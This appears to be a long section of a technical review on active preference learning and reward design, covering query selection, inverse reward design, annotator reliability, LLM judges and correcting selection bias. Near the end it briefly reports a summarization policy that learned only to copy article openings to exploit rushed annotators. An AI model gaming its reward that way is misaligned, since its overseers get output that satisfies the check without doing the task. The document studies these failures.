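Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave a gap in quality that careful selection would close. They construct a set of N prompts, all but one of which are alike. On the ordinary prompts, the better answer differs from the worse one in only one feature. On the remaining prompt, the better answer has less of that feature but more of a second one, which matters more to people.

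If the labeling budget T is much smaller than N, random selection will probably never reach the rare prompt. The labels then show only that the first feature is good, and the learned reward model picks the wrong answer on the rare prompt. This happens with probability at least 1 − 2T/N, which is 98% for 10,000 prompts and 100 labels. A rule that selects for uncertain feature differences would choose the rare prompt after one ordinary answer, as long as the prompt is in the pool.

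The result depends on measuring failure by the largest loss on any prompt, so a mistake on one prompt in 10,000 counts in full. In this example the loss on the rare prompt is about 9.2 points, but the average loss over all prompts is less than 0.001. The theorem therefore matters most when a rare mistake would be serious. It shows only that such a set of prompts exists, not that real prompts look like it.

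Das and colleagues' algorithm, APO, chooses the prompt and pair of answers with the most uncertain feature difference. They prove that the worst loss on any prompt shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels, apart from logarithmic factors, so four times as many labels halve the bound. The bound also grows with the number of features and with the square root of κ, the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a person prefers the first answer. κ is large when some comparisons have nearly certain outcomes, and it is about 101 if the most lopsided pair has a 99% favorite.

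Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that rules like this one waste labels on pairs that are uncertain but already decided. Suppose the reward model estimates that response A scores 3 points above B, give or take 2. The interval runs from 1 to 5, so A is the better response. For another pair the estimate is 0.2, give or take 0.5, so either response could be better. D-optimal and similar designs are based on the width of the interval, so they tend to choose the first pair. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the interval's half-width, which gives −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, and chooses the second.

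They prove that this can make a large difference. Suppose d pairs share no features, and the score gap is 1 for all but one pair, where it is ε. A rule based only on width needs on the order of d/ε² labels to get every pair right, while the greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

A second algorithm comes with an instance-dependent bound, meaning that the number of labels it needs depends on how hard the particular set of pairs is. The main quantity is

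ρ* = min over λ of max over z of (zᵀF(λ)⁻¹z) / (zᵀw)²

Here λ is the share of labels each pair receives, F(λ) is the Fisher information those shares produce, and zᵀw is a pair's true score gap. The numerator is the remaining uncertainty about a pair and the denominator is the square of its gap, so close pairs need more labels. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the number of labels needed by any method with the same guarantee. Their leading term is within a constant factor of this bound, about 2.8 if no true score gap exceeds 3 points but about 51 if gaps can reach 6.

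They describe theirs as the first instance-dependent guarantee for this problem, but that is true only for the narrower goal of ranking every pair in a pool correctly. Ji, He and Gu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, had already proved an instance-dependent bound on the order of d²/Δ² queries, where d is the number of features and Δ is a single measure of how far the best response leads the alternatives.

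### When the assumptions fail

The main results of Das and colleagues and of Zhao and Jun assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features and that people answer according to the Bradley–Terry formula or a similar one. Under these assumptions, an interval built from the labels contains the true score gap with high probability. Das and colleagues extend their results to broader classes of reward function in an appendix.

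The intervals for pair C are narrow but wrong. If the features don't record whether a proof is correct, more labels will narrow the interval around the wrong value, and both the width rule and the greedy rule will stop selecting the pair. The theory assumes that the features are sufficient, so a team can't use it to work out how many labels it needs to discover that they aren't.

Zhao and Jun also assume that no pair is an exact tie. If two poems are equally good, the interval always includes zero, so the greedy rule will keep returning to that pair as other pairs are settled. A team would need another way to filter out such pairs.

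The instance-dependent algorithm also has to ask all its queries a second time after choosing them adaptively, and it fits the final reward model to the new answers. It does this because the proof requires data whose selection did not depend on earlier answers. The greedy rule avoids the repeat queries but lacks the same general guarantee.

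## Asking designers to compare reward functions

Most acquisition rules pick pairs of responses, but the same information-gain calculation can pick sets of reward functions. The designer looks at the behavior each function produces and chooses the best function. The idea comes from inverse reward design, a method for inferring what someone wanted from a reward function they have already written.

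### A written reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer whose robot has to reach a target. She expects only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favors short routes and penalizes grass. The robot later comes to a patch of lava. Her function doesn't penalize lava because she never thought of it, so a robot that maximizes the function literally may drive straight in.

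None of Alice's test maps contained lava. A function with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behavior on those maps as the one she wrote, so her choice doesn't show which of the two she would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the function she wrote, called the proxy reward, as evidence about the true reward she had in mind, but only about which behavior is good in the training environment.

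Their observation model gives the probability that a designer whose true reward is r* will write the proxy w:

P(w | r*) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behavior that w induces)

The number β describes how well the designer chooses. If β is 0, the designer picks a proxy at random, and if β is very large, the designer almost always picks the best one. To get a probability, we divide the right-hand side by its sum over all the proxies the designer could have written. With only two proxies, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, where each proxy's score is β times the true reward of the behavior it leads to.

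Bayes' rule then turns the model around:

P(r* | w) ∝ P(w | r*) × P(r*)

The prior, P(r*), is the probability of a true reward before the designer wrote anything, and the posterior, P(r* | w), is its probability afterward. A true reward becomes more likely if a designer who held it would probably have written w. Alice's function is equally likely under the reward that penalizes lava and the one that gives it no weight, so their relative odds don't change.

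The sum over proxies takes a lot of computation, because finding each proxy's behavior means solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the sum with a sample of proxies. They also try a shortcut that treats the proxy's behavior as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, then applies a standard method for inferring rewards from demonstrations.

They tested the method on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The robot sampled reward functions from the posterior and planned for the worst case among them. It avoided lava more often than a robot that took the proxy literally. In another test, two sensors always agreed during training, much as length and accuracy coincided in the invented dataset of factual answers. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. The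 robot that took the proxy literally sometimes went to the lava, while the robot that planned for the worst case usually went to the target that both sensors agreed on.

Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and they expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to doing better.

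### What the best choice hides

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, developed a method for asking those questions. In their example, Alice is designing the reward for an agent that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a night flight. Suppose the training environment offers three flights:

| Flight | Cost to Alice, with layover and night | Cost if she didn't mind night flights |
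|---|---|---|
| $6, one stop, night | $14 | $11 |
| $7, nonstop, night | $10 | $7 |
| $8, one stop, day | $13 | $13 |

Alice first penalizes only the price, and the agent buys the $6 flight. She then adds a $5 penalty for each stop, and the agent buys the $7 flight, the best one for her. Alice stops there without realizing she forgot to penalize night flights. When the agent later has to choose between a cheap night flight and a slightly more expensive day flight, it buys the night flight, though Alice would prefer the day flight.

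The $7 flight is the best choice whether or not Alice minds flying at night, so we learn almost nothing about that preference when she chooses it. Suppose β is 1, we already know a layover costs her $5, and a night flight is equally likely to cost her $3 or nothing. She chooses among three reward functions, each leading to a different flight. She picks the one that leads to the $7 flight 98% of the time if she doesn't mind night flights and 94% of the time if she does. After she picks it, the probability that she minds night flights falls from 50% to 49%.

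Now suppose she can choose between only two reward functions, neither of which penalizes stops. One counts only the price and leads to the $6 flight. The other adds a $3 penalty for night flights and leads to the $8 flight. Neither flight is the one she wants. If she minds night flights, the $8 flight is better for her by $1, and she picks its reward function 73% of the time. If she doesn't, the $8 flight is worse by $2, and she picks its reward function 12% of the time. After she picks that function, the probability that she minds night flights rises from 50% to 86%. This question has an expected information gain of 0.30 bits, compared with 0.02 bits for the question with all three options.

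Removing the best option shows how Alice ranks the others, and she will need that ranking when the best option isn't available. Choosing the best of ten reward functions has only ten possible outcomes, but enough pairwise comparisons can establish their complete order, which has about 3.6 million possibilities.

### How the algorithm builds a query

Active inverse reward design repeats these steps:

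1. It keeps a probability for every candidate true reward, starting with equal ones.
2. It selects a small set of reward functions whose comparison should be most informative. This set is the query.
3. The designer picks the function that leads to the best behavior in the training environment.
4. It updates the probabilities with the observation model, counting only the functions in the query as alternatives.

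The last step takes much less computation than in the original method, because the sum covers perhaps five reward functions instead of thousands. The algorithm also draws its queries from a fixed pool of reward functions and plans the behavior for each beforehand, so the designer doesn't have to wait for planning between questions. The pool can be small because many reward functions lead to the same behavior. Mindermann and colleagues used a pool of 100.

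Even a pool of 100 reward functions contains about 75 million sets of five, so the algorithm starts with one randomly chosen function and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the expected information gain until the query has five. This takes around 500 evaluations.

Choosing among whole reward functions can be hard if they differ in many ways. Mindermann and colleagues therefore designed a second kind of query, the feature query, in which the designer sets the weights of one or a few features while the algorithm fixes the rest. They imagine an interface with sliders that show how each weight affects the agent's behavior.

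The fixed weights affect how much a feature query can reveal. Suppose Alice sets only the night-flight penalty. If the algorithm fixes the stop penalty at $5, the agent buys the $7 flight for any night penalty below $6, so her setting would reveal little. If the algorithm fixes the stop penalty at zero, the agent switches from the $6 flight to the $8 flight when the night penalty passes $2, so Alice has to decide which one she prefers. The algorithm chooses the free features one at a time and adjusts the fixed weights by gradient descent after a small random search. In the slowest case, this took a few seconds per query on one graphics processor.

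### Results with simulated designers

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method in two kinds of environment. In one, the agent picked one of 100 flights, each described by 20 random features. In the other, it moved through a 10×10 grid with walls and 20 hot or cold objects, approaching the hot ones and avoiding the cold ones. The features were the agent's distances from the 20 objects. Most experiments used a million candidates for the true reward.

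A simulated designer answered 20 queries about one training environment. The agent then planned in 100 unseen environments using the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The researchers measured the agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it earned than an agent that knew the true reward function.

The first experiment used randomly chosen queries to test whether asking designers to choose from small sets of reward functions helps. It reduced the number of candidate rewards to 10,000 so that full inverse reward design, in which the designer picks from every available function, could also be run. After as few as five queries, small random sets led to lower regret than the full method. Larger sets did better on the first query because they quickly find the best behavior in the training environment. Small sets become more useful once the remaining uncertainty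 is about suboptimal behavior.

Actively choosing the queries improved the results further. With sets of five reward functions, the algorithm did substantially better than random queries and full inverse reward design, and its advantage over random queries grew over time. It also matched a much slower search that scored 10,000 random queries each time. For feature queries, choosing both the free features and the fixed weights worked best, but choosing only the free features still worked well.

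Queries can use a different kind of reward function from the true reward. In one experiment, the true reward was quadratic, so it depended on products of features as well as the features themselves. With 20 features, it had 210 quadratic terms. Mindermann and colleagues asked only about linear rewards, which are weighted sums of features, and feature queries still led to lower regret than random queries or the full method. This is possible because the inference depends on the behavior a reward function produces, which a designer can judge however complicated their preferences are.

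When the algorithm in the same experiment wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, its candidates did not include the true reward. It became nearly certain about the reward, but regret in the test environments stayed high. This is the same failure as an ensemble that agrees on a wrong score, and choosing questions by information gain would not reveal it.

The other experiments avoided this failure because the true reward was always one of the candidates. The simulated designer also answered using the same formula that the algorithm used to interpret the answers, with β set to 0.5 for both. Real designers may make mistakes that the formula doesn't describe, such as consistently overlooking one feature. Mindermann and colleagues did no user studies. They found that larger queries reduced total regret, but this result assumes that people answer larger queries just as accurately, which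 they call unrealistic.

It is also unclear whether asking about reward functions is better than asking about behavior directly. If Alice judges two functions only by the flights an agent would buy under each, she is in effect answering an ordinary preference comparison. Mindermann and colleagues argue that reward queries still have advantages. Reward functions are easier to search than trajectories, and each trajectory in a reward query is the best one for some reward, so it should be easier to understand than a random one. A slider also covers many reward functions at once. The researchers did not test their method against trajectory comparisons, but said they wanted to.

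### Features that the training environment lacks

Queries can't reveal the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment, however well the algorithm chooses them. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a feature's weight affects the designer's choice only through its product with the feature's value. If that value is zero in every possible behavior, the weight drops out of the observation model, and the designer's answers don't change the probabilities assigned to it.

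The same is true of a feature that is always present in the same amount. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting a feature by a constant leaves the posterior unchanged. If every training flight flew at night, the night penalty would be the same for all of them, and Alice's choices would reveal nothing about it. Mindermann and colleagues suggested fixing this by designing new environments. In two later methods, designers answer questions about several environments instead of one.

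#### Proposing new environments

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, observe that engineers already revise reward functions whenever a new situation exposes a fault. Their algorithm tries to find those situations earlier. It keeps a posterior over the true reward, proposes an environment to the designer, and asks for a reward function that works there. The designer can write it for all the environments so far or for the new one alone. The second option follows *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), whose method lets a designer write a separate proxy for each training environment and infers one true reward from all of them.

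He and Dragan tested this on a simplified driving task in which a car has to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones. An environment is one arrangement of these objects. Each round, the algorithm samples 64 arrangements and 500 reward functions from the posterior. It plans a trajectory for every combination, 32,000 in all, and proposes the arrangement with the highest expected information gain. This took about four minutes.

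With simulated designers, the algorithm led to lower regret than proposing either random arrangements or the most crowded ones. The researchers measured regret on a different distribution of arrangements, in which the other cars started within a tighter range around the main car. Some of the most useful proposals looked easy, including a nearly empty road on which the current reward function caused a crash.

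He and Dragan also ran the only test of these driving methods with people, recruiting 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts produced 36 reward designs across four rounds, three ways of choosing environments and three random starting points. The researchers counted how often the resulting cars broke seven rules, such as not colliding or leaving the road. The cars broke the fewest rules on average when the algorithm had chosen the environments. The algorithm also found cases that the rules would have missed, such as near-collisions. The study is small, and fewer violations don't necessarily mean that a reward function matches what the expert wanted.

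Designers can add a feature partway through, and the algorithm then recalculates its posterior from all the earlier answers with that feature included. But they have to notice that a feature is missing. The algorithm can help by proposing an environment where the car behaves badly, but only if that environment is in the set it samples from. He and Dragan say that the method works best when this set includes every situation the car will meet after deployment.

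#### Asking about environments as the agent meets them

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) groups the environments that an agent encounters after deployment into batches and chooses one set of reward functions to ask about for each batch. A person picks the best function separately for each environment, and the system carries the updated probabilities over to the next batch. Until the probabilities settle, the agent plans cautiously by subtracting the variance of the reward from its expected value.

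Liampas compared this with active inverse reward design on 12×12 grids, using simulated answers. With a single training environment, regret came close to zero after about 50 queries, but the algorithm never fully identified the true reward. With batches, it found the true reward after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the batch settings. It needed the fewest answers when it asked one question about ten environments. The comparison may understate what active inverse reward design can do, because Liampas chose queries for both methods with a procedure that takes less compute than the one in the best version of active inverse reward design.

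In another experiment, each new batch of environments introduced features that had been zero in all the earlier ones. The system needed about 40 answers to reach the best performance, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. The system can therefore learn missing weights from new environments with a modest number of extra answers. But the features were already on its list, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a feature that nobody had thought to measure.

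Cautious planning made the agent's results more predictable, but while the system was still uncertain, the agent took very safe routes that earned much less reward. Asking for one answer per batch of environments instead of one per environment would have saved labor, but it didn't work. The same reward function could be the best in some environments and the worst in others, and the probabilities never converged on one function.

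### Whether language models have an equivalent

Nobody seems to have published a direct equivalent of active inverse reward design for language models as of late 2026, though some methods share parts of it. The closest is in *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026), which turns Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as whether a response overstates certainty or gives overly harsh feedback. A language model scores responses on the criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers fitted the initial weights to rankings made by a language model, then changed some of them by hand.

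Changing a weight had mostly predictable effects. Raising the reward for conservative arguments and lowering it for liberal ones moved all three trained models toward conservative positions, including on topics left out of training. Raising the reward for fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful.

This resembles a feature query, because a developer sets one weight and holds the others fixed. But the developer chooses which weight to change, while active inverse reward design would keep a distribution over all the weights and ask about the most informative ones. The unseen-feature problem also appears here. Gaebler and colleagues used only 89 of the 329 criteria because many of the others described behavior that rarely or never occurred in their experiments, so the data contained little information about their weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which also trains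 language models on checklists of criteria, leaves learning a weight for each criterion to future work.

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) asks people to compare reward functions for simulated robots. A language model writes six reward functions as code, and the researchers train an agent on each one. A person picks the best and worst videos of the resulting behavior, and the language model uses those choices to write six more. Five rounds are equivalent to 49 comparisons. In simulation, conventional methods that learn a reward model from scratch failed on most tasks with 49 comparisons and still fell noticeably short on most of the harder tasks with 15,000. In trials with real people, participants taught a simulated humanoid to jump like a person. The method doesn't keep a distribution over what people want or choose comparisons for their information gain, and much of its efficiency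 may come from what the language model already knows about writing reward functions.

*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) uses information gain to choose the prompts that are most informative about which of several language models is best. The candidates are already trained, so the answers identify the best model but not what people value.

One obstacle to combining these ideas is the amount of training required. Active inverse reward design requires knowing the behavior that each reward function would produce, and with a pool of 100 functions that could mean training 100 language models. A team could avoid this by sampling a fixed set of responses to each prompt and showing the developer which response each reward function scores highest. Different prompts would take the place of He and Dragan's environments. A developer could then see that one set of weights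 gives the top score to a short correct answer while another gives it to a long wrong one. However, a policy trained on either set of weights might produce responses outside the sample, and the developer's answer would not cover those.

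## Getting reliable answers to hard comparisons

A selected comparison is useful only if someone can answer it well, but selection rules tend to pick comparisons that people find hard. Annotators may see little difference between the two responses, or may not know enough to judge them. Their labels can then be noisier than labels for random pairs, which offsets some of the benefit of selection.

### Why selected pairs are often close

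Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) prove in *S-EPOA* that ensemble disagreement favors pairs of nearly equal quality if the errors in the members' scores have the same variance for every response. Real ensembles may be less certain about unfamiliar responses, so a pair with a large quality gap can still rank high in disagreement.

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same tendency on simulated control tasks. The simulated labeler skipped any pair whose true rewards were too close. On four tasks, it could answer 13% to 32% of the pairs selected by Shin and colleagues' disagreement rule, and 36% to 50% of those selected by a plain reward-learning baseline.

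People also make more mistakes on close pairs. When Mu, Luan and colleagues asked people which of two clips showed better behavior, their answers matched the true reward less often as the gap in reward between the clips shrank.

### Filtering out ambiguous pairs

Gleave and Irving found that choosing the summary comparisons with predictions closest to 50% did no better than choosing at random. They conjectured that aleatoric uncertainty varies so much between pairs of summaries that it masks epistemic uncertainty, so the rule picks pairs that people disagree about. This can't be the whole explanation, because choosing by ensemble variance, which is meant to exclude aleatoric uncertainty, also did no better than random.

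*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) filters out ambiguous pairs. It averages the entropy of the predictions from 20 reward heads for each pair and drops the pair if the average exceeds 0.6. With natural logarithms, entropy peaks at 0.693 for a 50% prediction and equals 0.6 at probabilities of 0.29 and 0.71, so AERO drops a pair if all the heads predict the same probability between those two values.

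Because the filter averages the heads' entropies, it keeps pairs on which they confidently disagree. In the earlier example of four reward models, all four predicted 50% on pair A, so its average entropy is 0.693 and the filter would drop it. On pair B, two predicted 5% and two predicted 95%. Each prediction has an entropy of about 0.2, so the filter would keep B.

The filter gave AERO a small advantage in the second half of training and reduced the number of training pairs by about 5.5%. However, the simulated labeler was a reward model that always answered without noise, so the experiment couldn't test the main reason to use such a filter, which is to protect against unreliable human answers.

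A filter like this can also discard pairs that need labels. If all the heads give equal weight to length and accuracy, they will all predict about 50% for a short correct answer against a long wrong one, and the filter will treat the pair as ambiguous. AERO leaves the filter off for the first eight rounds because untrained heads can't reliably identify ambiguity. The filter dropped many more pairs just after it came on than later, so some of those early pairs probably looked ambiguous only because the heads had seen too few labels.

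### Letting people decline to choose

Annotators can identify some ambiguous pairs themselves if they are allowed to skip a pair or mark it as equal. Skips and "equal" labels should affect training differently. An "equal" label trains the reward model to bring the two scores closer together, which is right if the responses differ only in length and length doesn't matter. But if an annotator can't tell which of two proofs is correct, they should be able to skip the pair, because an "equal" label would train the model to score a correct proof no higher than a wrong one.

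CLARIFY discards skipped pairs when it trains the reward model but uses them to predict which other pairs people will be able to answer. It trains an embedding of short clips of behavior that places two clips far apart if people could choose between them and close together if people skipped the pair. A second training term groups the preferred clips together and the rejected ones together. CLARIFY then samples pairs more often at distances where people usually gave an answer, and from that sample picks the pairs on which the ensemble disagrees most.

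In the user study, people compared 1.5-second clips of a simulated walking robot, with 100 labels per run and three runs per method:

| | CLARIFY | Disagreement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs people could answer | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Average score of the trained policy | 421 | 266 |

If both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, an answer that is right 87% of the time provides about 0.44 bits, and one that is right 67% of the time provides about 0.08. The improvement in accuracy therefore matters more than the extra answers. The researchers did the labeling themselves and already knew the tasks, so we don't know whether hired annotators would do as well.

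Asking only about the easiest pairs can make results worse. When Mu, Hu and colleagues chose only the distances at which people were most likely to answer, success on a dial-turning task fell from 77.5% to 61.3%, probably because the selected pairs were too similar to each other. Favoring easy pairs may also be a problem for language models, where an important comparison might be between a correct proof and one with a subtle mistake.

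### Asking again, or asking someone else

If each answer to a pair is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three people is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of five about 68%. If each answer is right 90% of the time, a majority of three is right about 97% of the time. Repeated labels therefore improve accuracy slowly on the hardest pairs, and paying for them leaves less money for new comparisons.

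Repeated labels can also show why a pair is hard. If ten people split evenly and each gives the same answer a week later, their preferences differ. If they change their answers, they may not have a firm preference.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured this second kind of instability in a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user. Ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and chose the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. Where they had originally called one answer only slightly better, they repeated their choice in 17 of 29 cases (59%). This sample is too small to rule out chance. The researchers then tested their models only on pairs where people had called one answer "much better".

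Choosing a better annotator may help more than repeating the question. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) point out in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* that three prominent language-model projects treated their feedback as coming from one person, even though annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. They give each annotator a cost and a reliability β, and multiply the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by β.

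Suppose a crowdworker has a β of 0.4 and an expert has a β of 2.2. If A is better by 1 point, the crowdworker picks it 60% of the time and the expert 90%, and the expert's answer carries about 19 times as much information. If A is better by 5 points, the crowdworker picks it 88% of the time, and the expert's answer carries only about twice as much information. If the expert costs five times as much, a team should use the expert only for close pairs.

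At each step, the algorithm either asks an annotator or acts on what it has already learned. It plans several steps ahead, weighing the value of an answer against its cost. In a simulated task of recommending research papers, it outperformed methods that asked questions only during a fixed initial period, and choosing a specific annotator worked better than leaving the choice open.

The method assumes that annotators share values and differ only in how reliably they express them. It also draws pairs at random. Combining it with an acquisition rule would mean choosing the pair and the annotator together, which these experiments did not test.

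### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A language model that reasons before answering can judge many comparisons better than a reward model, but it takes much longer. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) send it only the pairs the reward model is uncertain about. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 6,766 human comparisons and measured its uncertainty by how far a new pair's features lie from those of the training pairs. Pairs whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which can pick either response or call a tie.

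The researchers compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. RM-Bench is the harder of the two benchmarks because its wrong answers often have a more appealing style.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Reward model alone | Uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 24% | 87.3% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 92.3% |
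| RM-Bench | 44% | 68.0% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending only uncertain pairs to the judge gave about two-thirds of the gain from judging every pair, with a quarter of the calls. The effect on policy training was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the trained policy's win rate was 28.1% with no judge, 28.5% with random routing and 29.8% with uncertainty routing, which sent about 18% of the comparisons to the judge. The judge's answers went directly into policy training and did not update the reward model. Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest that future work could send the most uncertain pairs to people.

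*COACT* (Xu, Parmar et al., 2026) divides the labeling between the language model being trained and a stronger one. The smaller model answers each math or physics problem eight times. Its most common final answer becomes the preferred response, and its least common becomes the rejected one. Problems with inconsistent answers go to GPT-5, along with some consistent ones that lie far from problems the smaller model has already answered correctly. The remaining pairs go into training unchecked.

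After four rounds of 300 labels each, CoAct raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on grade-school math problems from 23.5% to 43.6%. The best competing selection rule reached 39.4%, and random selection reached 34.6%. On harder competition problems, CoAct did worse than random selection in the first two rounds, probably because the model was too weak to label its own answers. The gains nearly disappeared with Qwen3 4B on the grade-school problems, where every method ended between 93.6% and 94.8%.

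GPT-5 stood in for human annotators throughout and could refer to the correct answers. Results were similar without access to those answers, which Xu, Parmar and colleagues take as evidence that strong models can replace people. That is plausible for math, where an answer is right or wrong, but the results are weaker evidence for comparisons of tone or tact.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

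Routing can't correct an error that the reward model and the judge share. If both are biased toward lists, the judge will confirm the reward model's choice, and the new label will strengthen the bias. Routing by uncertainty also never sends the judge a pair on which the reward model is confidently wrong, like pair C in the earlier example.

Agreement is weak evidence that a label is right. For 6,381 AERO pairs from prompts with low ensemble disagreement, the ensemble's labels matched the simulated labeler's only 76.4% of the time. AERO uses those labels to train the policy but never the reward model, so the errors can't feed back into the ensemble. In CoAct, GPT-5 found errors in 83% to 87% of the consistent pairs flagged as far from problems the model had answered correctly.

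Xu, Parmar and colleagues also prove a result about when AI labels help. If a team has N correct labels and M labels from a model that is wrong with probability ε, training without the model's labels leaves a gap to the best policy that is larger by a factor of at least

√(1 + M(1 − 2ε)² / N)

With 300 correct labels, 1,200 AI labels and an error rate of 24%, the factor is about 1.4. But the theorem assumes the AI's errors are random flips, which partly cancel out. A judge that always prefers the longer answer makes errors in the same direction, so more of its labels would make the reward model more confident in the wrong rule.

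Different models sometimes make different mistakes. On the ordinary chat questions in RewardBench, the reward model alone got 95.8% right and DeepSeek-R1 alone got 95.5%, but the routed combination got 98.3%. Measuring this gain required known answers, which a team won't have for unfamiliar responses. To check for a similar gain there, the team would need people to judge a random sample of the pairs on which the reward model and the judge agree, and some of the pairs on which they differ.

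### When people have no settled preference

People may not have an opinion about a kind of response they have never seen. For example, someone asked whether a chatbot should mention an illness they told it about months ago may never have considered the question. If the form requires a choice, they will make one even if they have no opinion.

A forced answer can have a large effect in a region with few labels. The training penalty on a single answer keeps shrinking as the gap between the two scores grows, so the reward model learns as large a gap as its other data and settings allow. Labels from ten people who split evenly would bring the gap toward zero, but a targeted pair may get only one label. A Bayesian linear head that ignores the answers when estimating uncertainty, like the one in *RewardUQ*, would also become more certain about the region, making further queries there less likely.

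People who don't know how to judge a pair may also use the same shortcut. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project in which Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries, and the policy learned only to copy each article's opening sentences. Ziegler's team blamed time pressure, because copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy. More annotators under the same pressure would have repeated the bias.

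A labeling form could include "I don't have a preference yet" as a separate option from "these are equal". When someone chooses it, the team could ask again later, or have people discuss the case and write a guideline before anyone labels it.

### Time, agreement and cost

Researchers rarely measure how long annotators take on targeted pairs or how often they agree. The CLARIFY study reports how many pairs people answered and how accurately, but not how long they took. Gleave and Irving assumed five minutes per summary comparison, so 100,000 comparisons would take about four years of full-time work. Xu, Lu and colleagues timed their judge, but it was a language model. Processing RewardBench took 540 seconds when they sent the judge 719 uncertain pairs and 361 seconds when they sent it 719 random pairs.

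*Beyond Labels* (2026) timed 101 online annotators to model how long people take to pick or rank words by sentiment. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of responses before choosing one. Annotators who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with other annotators, while those who reread the text were more likely to agree. A labeling tool could record these reading patterns and flag hard pairs without asking annotators anything extra.

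A team could measure how targeting affects annotators' speed and consistency by giving the same annotators a mix of 100 targeted pairs and 100 random ones, without telling them which are which, and repeating some of each a few days later. If targeted pairs take 50% longer to answer, a selection method has to cut the number of labels by more than a third before it saves any annotation time.

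## Retraining on the selected labels and handling the uncertainty that remains

Once people have answered the selected comparisons, the team adds the answers to the training data and retrains the reward model. The selected inputs are deliberately unusual, so the training data no longer resembles most of what the reward model will score. Some uncertainty remains after retraining because people can't label every comparison, and developers can handle it by lowering uncertain rewards during policy training.

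### How selection skews the fit

A skewed sample does no lasting harm if some setting of the reward model's weights predicts the true probability of people's choices on every pair. The average training penalty on a pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one, so that setting minimizes the total penalty whichever pairs the team selects. With enough labels, training should find it, as long as the selected pairs vary in every feature that matters and selection depends only on the responses and earlier answers. The argument fails if the team discards new labels because they contradict the reward model.

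The outcome is different if no single setting is right everywhere. Suppose a bulleted list makes a how-to guide better by 1 point and any other answer worse by 1 point. People choose the answer with the list 73% of the time for how-to questions and 27% of the time for the rest. The reward model has only one weight for lists, so its value has to be a compromise that depends on the mix of questions. How-to questions make up 20% of what users ask but 80% of the selected labels, because the ensemble disagrees about them most.

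| Labels | How-to share | List chosen | Fitted weight on lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 36% | −0.57 |
| Selected | 80% | 64% | +0.57 |
| Half random, half selected | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Training on the selected labels makes the reward model favor lists, although most users would be better off without them. A million more labels selected in the same way would produce the same weight on lists. A reward model with separate weights for the two kinds of question would learn +1 and −1 from any of the three mixes.

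### Weighting the labels back

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights that undo this skew. In the example, each how-to label would count for a quarter of a normal label and each of the others for four, which restores the 20% share and the weight of −0.57. Their formula handles the general case, in which a team draws M items one at a time from a pool of N without putting any back. The weight on the m-th item is

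v = 1 + ((N − M)/(N − m)) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

Here q is the probability the selection rule gave that item when it was drawn. With a pool of 1,000 pairs and 100 labels, the first pair drawn gets a weight of 0.32 if the rule was four times as likely to pick it as a random draw, and 3.70 if the rule was a quarter as likely. If selection is random, or if the team labels the whole pool, every weight is 1.

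The correction requires every pair in the pool to have some chance of selection. Always taking the top-ranked pairs gives most pairs no chance, and so does DUO's filter, which discards every pair on which the reward models agree. Farquhar and colleagues suggest either turning the scores into selection probabilities or picking at random a fraction ε of the time and following the rule otherwise. With ε at 10%, no weight can exceed 10, so a single mistaken label can't dominate the fit.

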